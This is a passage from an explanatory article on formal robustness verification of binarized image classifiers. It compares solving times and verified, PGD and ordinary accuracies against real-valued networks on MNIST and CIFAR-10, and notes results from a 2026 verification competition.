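Training made an even bigger difference. For a large MNIST network trained for ε = 0.3, a penalty on large thresholds cut the average solving time from over 2,400 seconds to 0.005 seconds. Without the penalty, some images reached the one-hour limit. Ordinary accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the same penalty cut the time from 206 seconds to 0.009 seconds, but ordinary accuracy fell from 53.91% to 35.17%.

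With these methods, the verifier resolved every image in both test sets. The next table compares the results with those of Xiao and colleagues' real-valued networks of the same architectures. For the real-valued networks, the last column gives only the proved share, and the large ones were tested on just 1,000 images.

| Setting | Size | Binarized: ordinary | Binarized: PGD | Binarized: exact | Real-valued: ordinary | Real-valued: proved |
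|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 97.44% | 93.47% | 89.29% | 98.68% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 98.95% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 94.31% | 80.70% | 66.42% | 97.33% | 80.68% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% | 97.54% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 46.58% | 33.70% | 26.13% | 61.12% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 61.41% | 41.4% |
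| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 37.75% | 24.60% | 18.93% | 40.45% | 20.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 42.81% | 19.8% |

Verification took at most 0.18 seconds per image on average, or about half an hour for 10,000 images. That is 338 to 2,441 times faster than for the real-valued networks.

Jia and Rinard's description of the verified accuracies as comparable in most cases is generous to the binarized networks. The small binarized network is at least 14 points less robust than its real-valued counterpart on MNIST at 0.3 and almost 20 points less robust on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The large binarized networks have higher verified accuracy than their real-valued counterparts on MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but verification of the real-valued networks timed out on 24.1% and 5.4% of images, respectively, so those comparisons remain unresolved. Binarization also lowers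 ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 points on MNIST and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

PGD overestimates the exact accuracy of these networks by 4 to 14 points. A binarized unit jumps between 0 and 1, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack has to use a substitute gradient. Jia and Rinard compared several substitutes on the large CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, using each for both training and the attack. With one substitute, PGD accuracy was 24.98% and exact accuracy was 14.70%. With another, PGD accuracy was 24.69% and exact accuracy was 20.08%. The first network therefore had slightly higher PGD accuracy, although its exact accuracy was 5.38 points lower.

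Binarization alone does not make a network easy to verify. The traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition are also binarized, and two of the three classify more than 95% of unperturbed German test images correctly. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN left nine unresolved. Jia and Rinard's solver did not take part.
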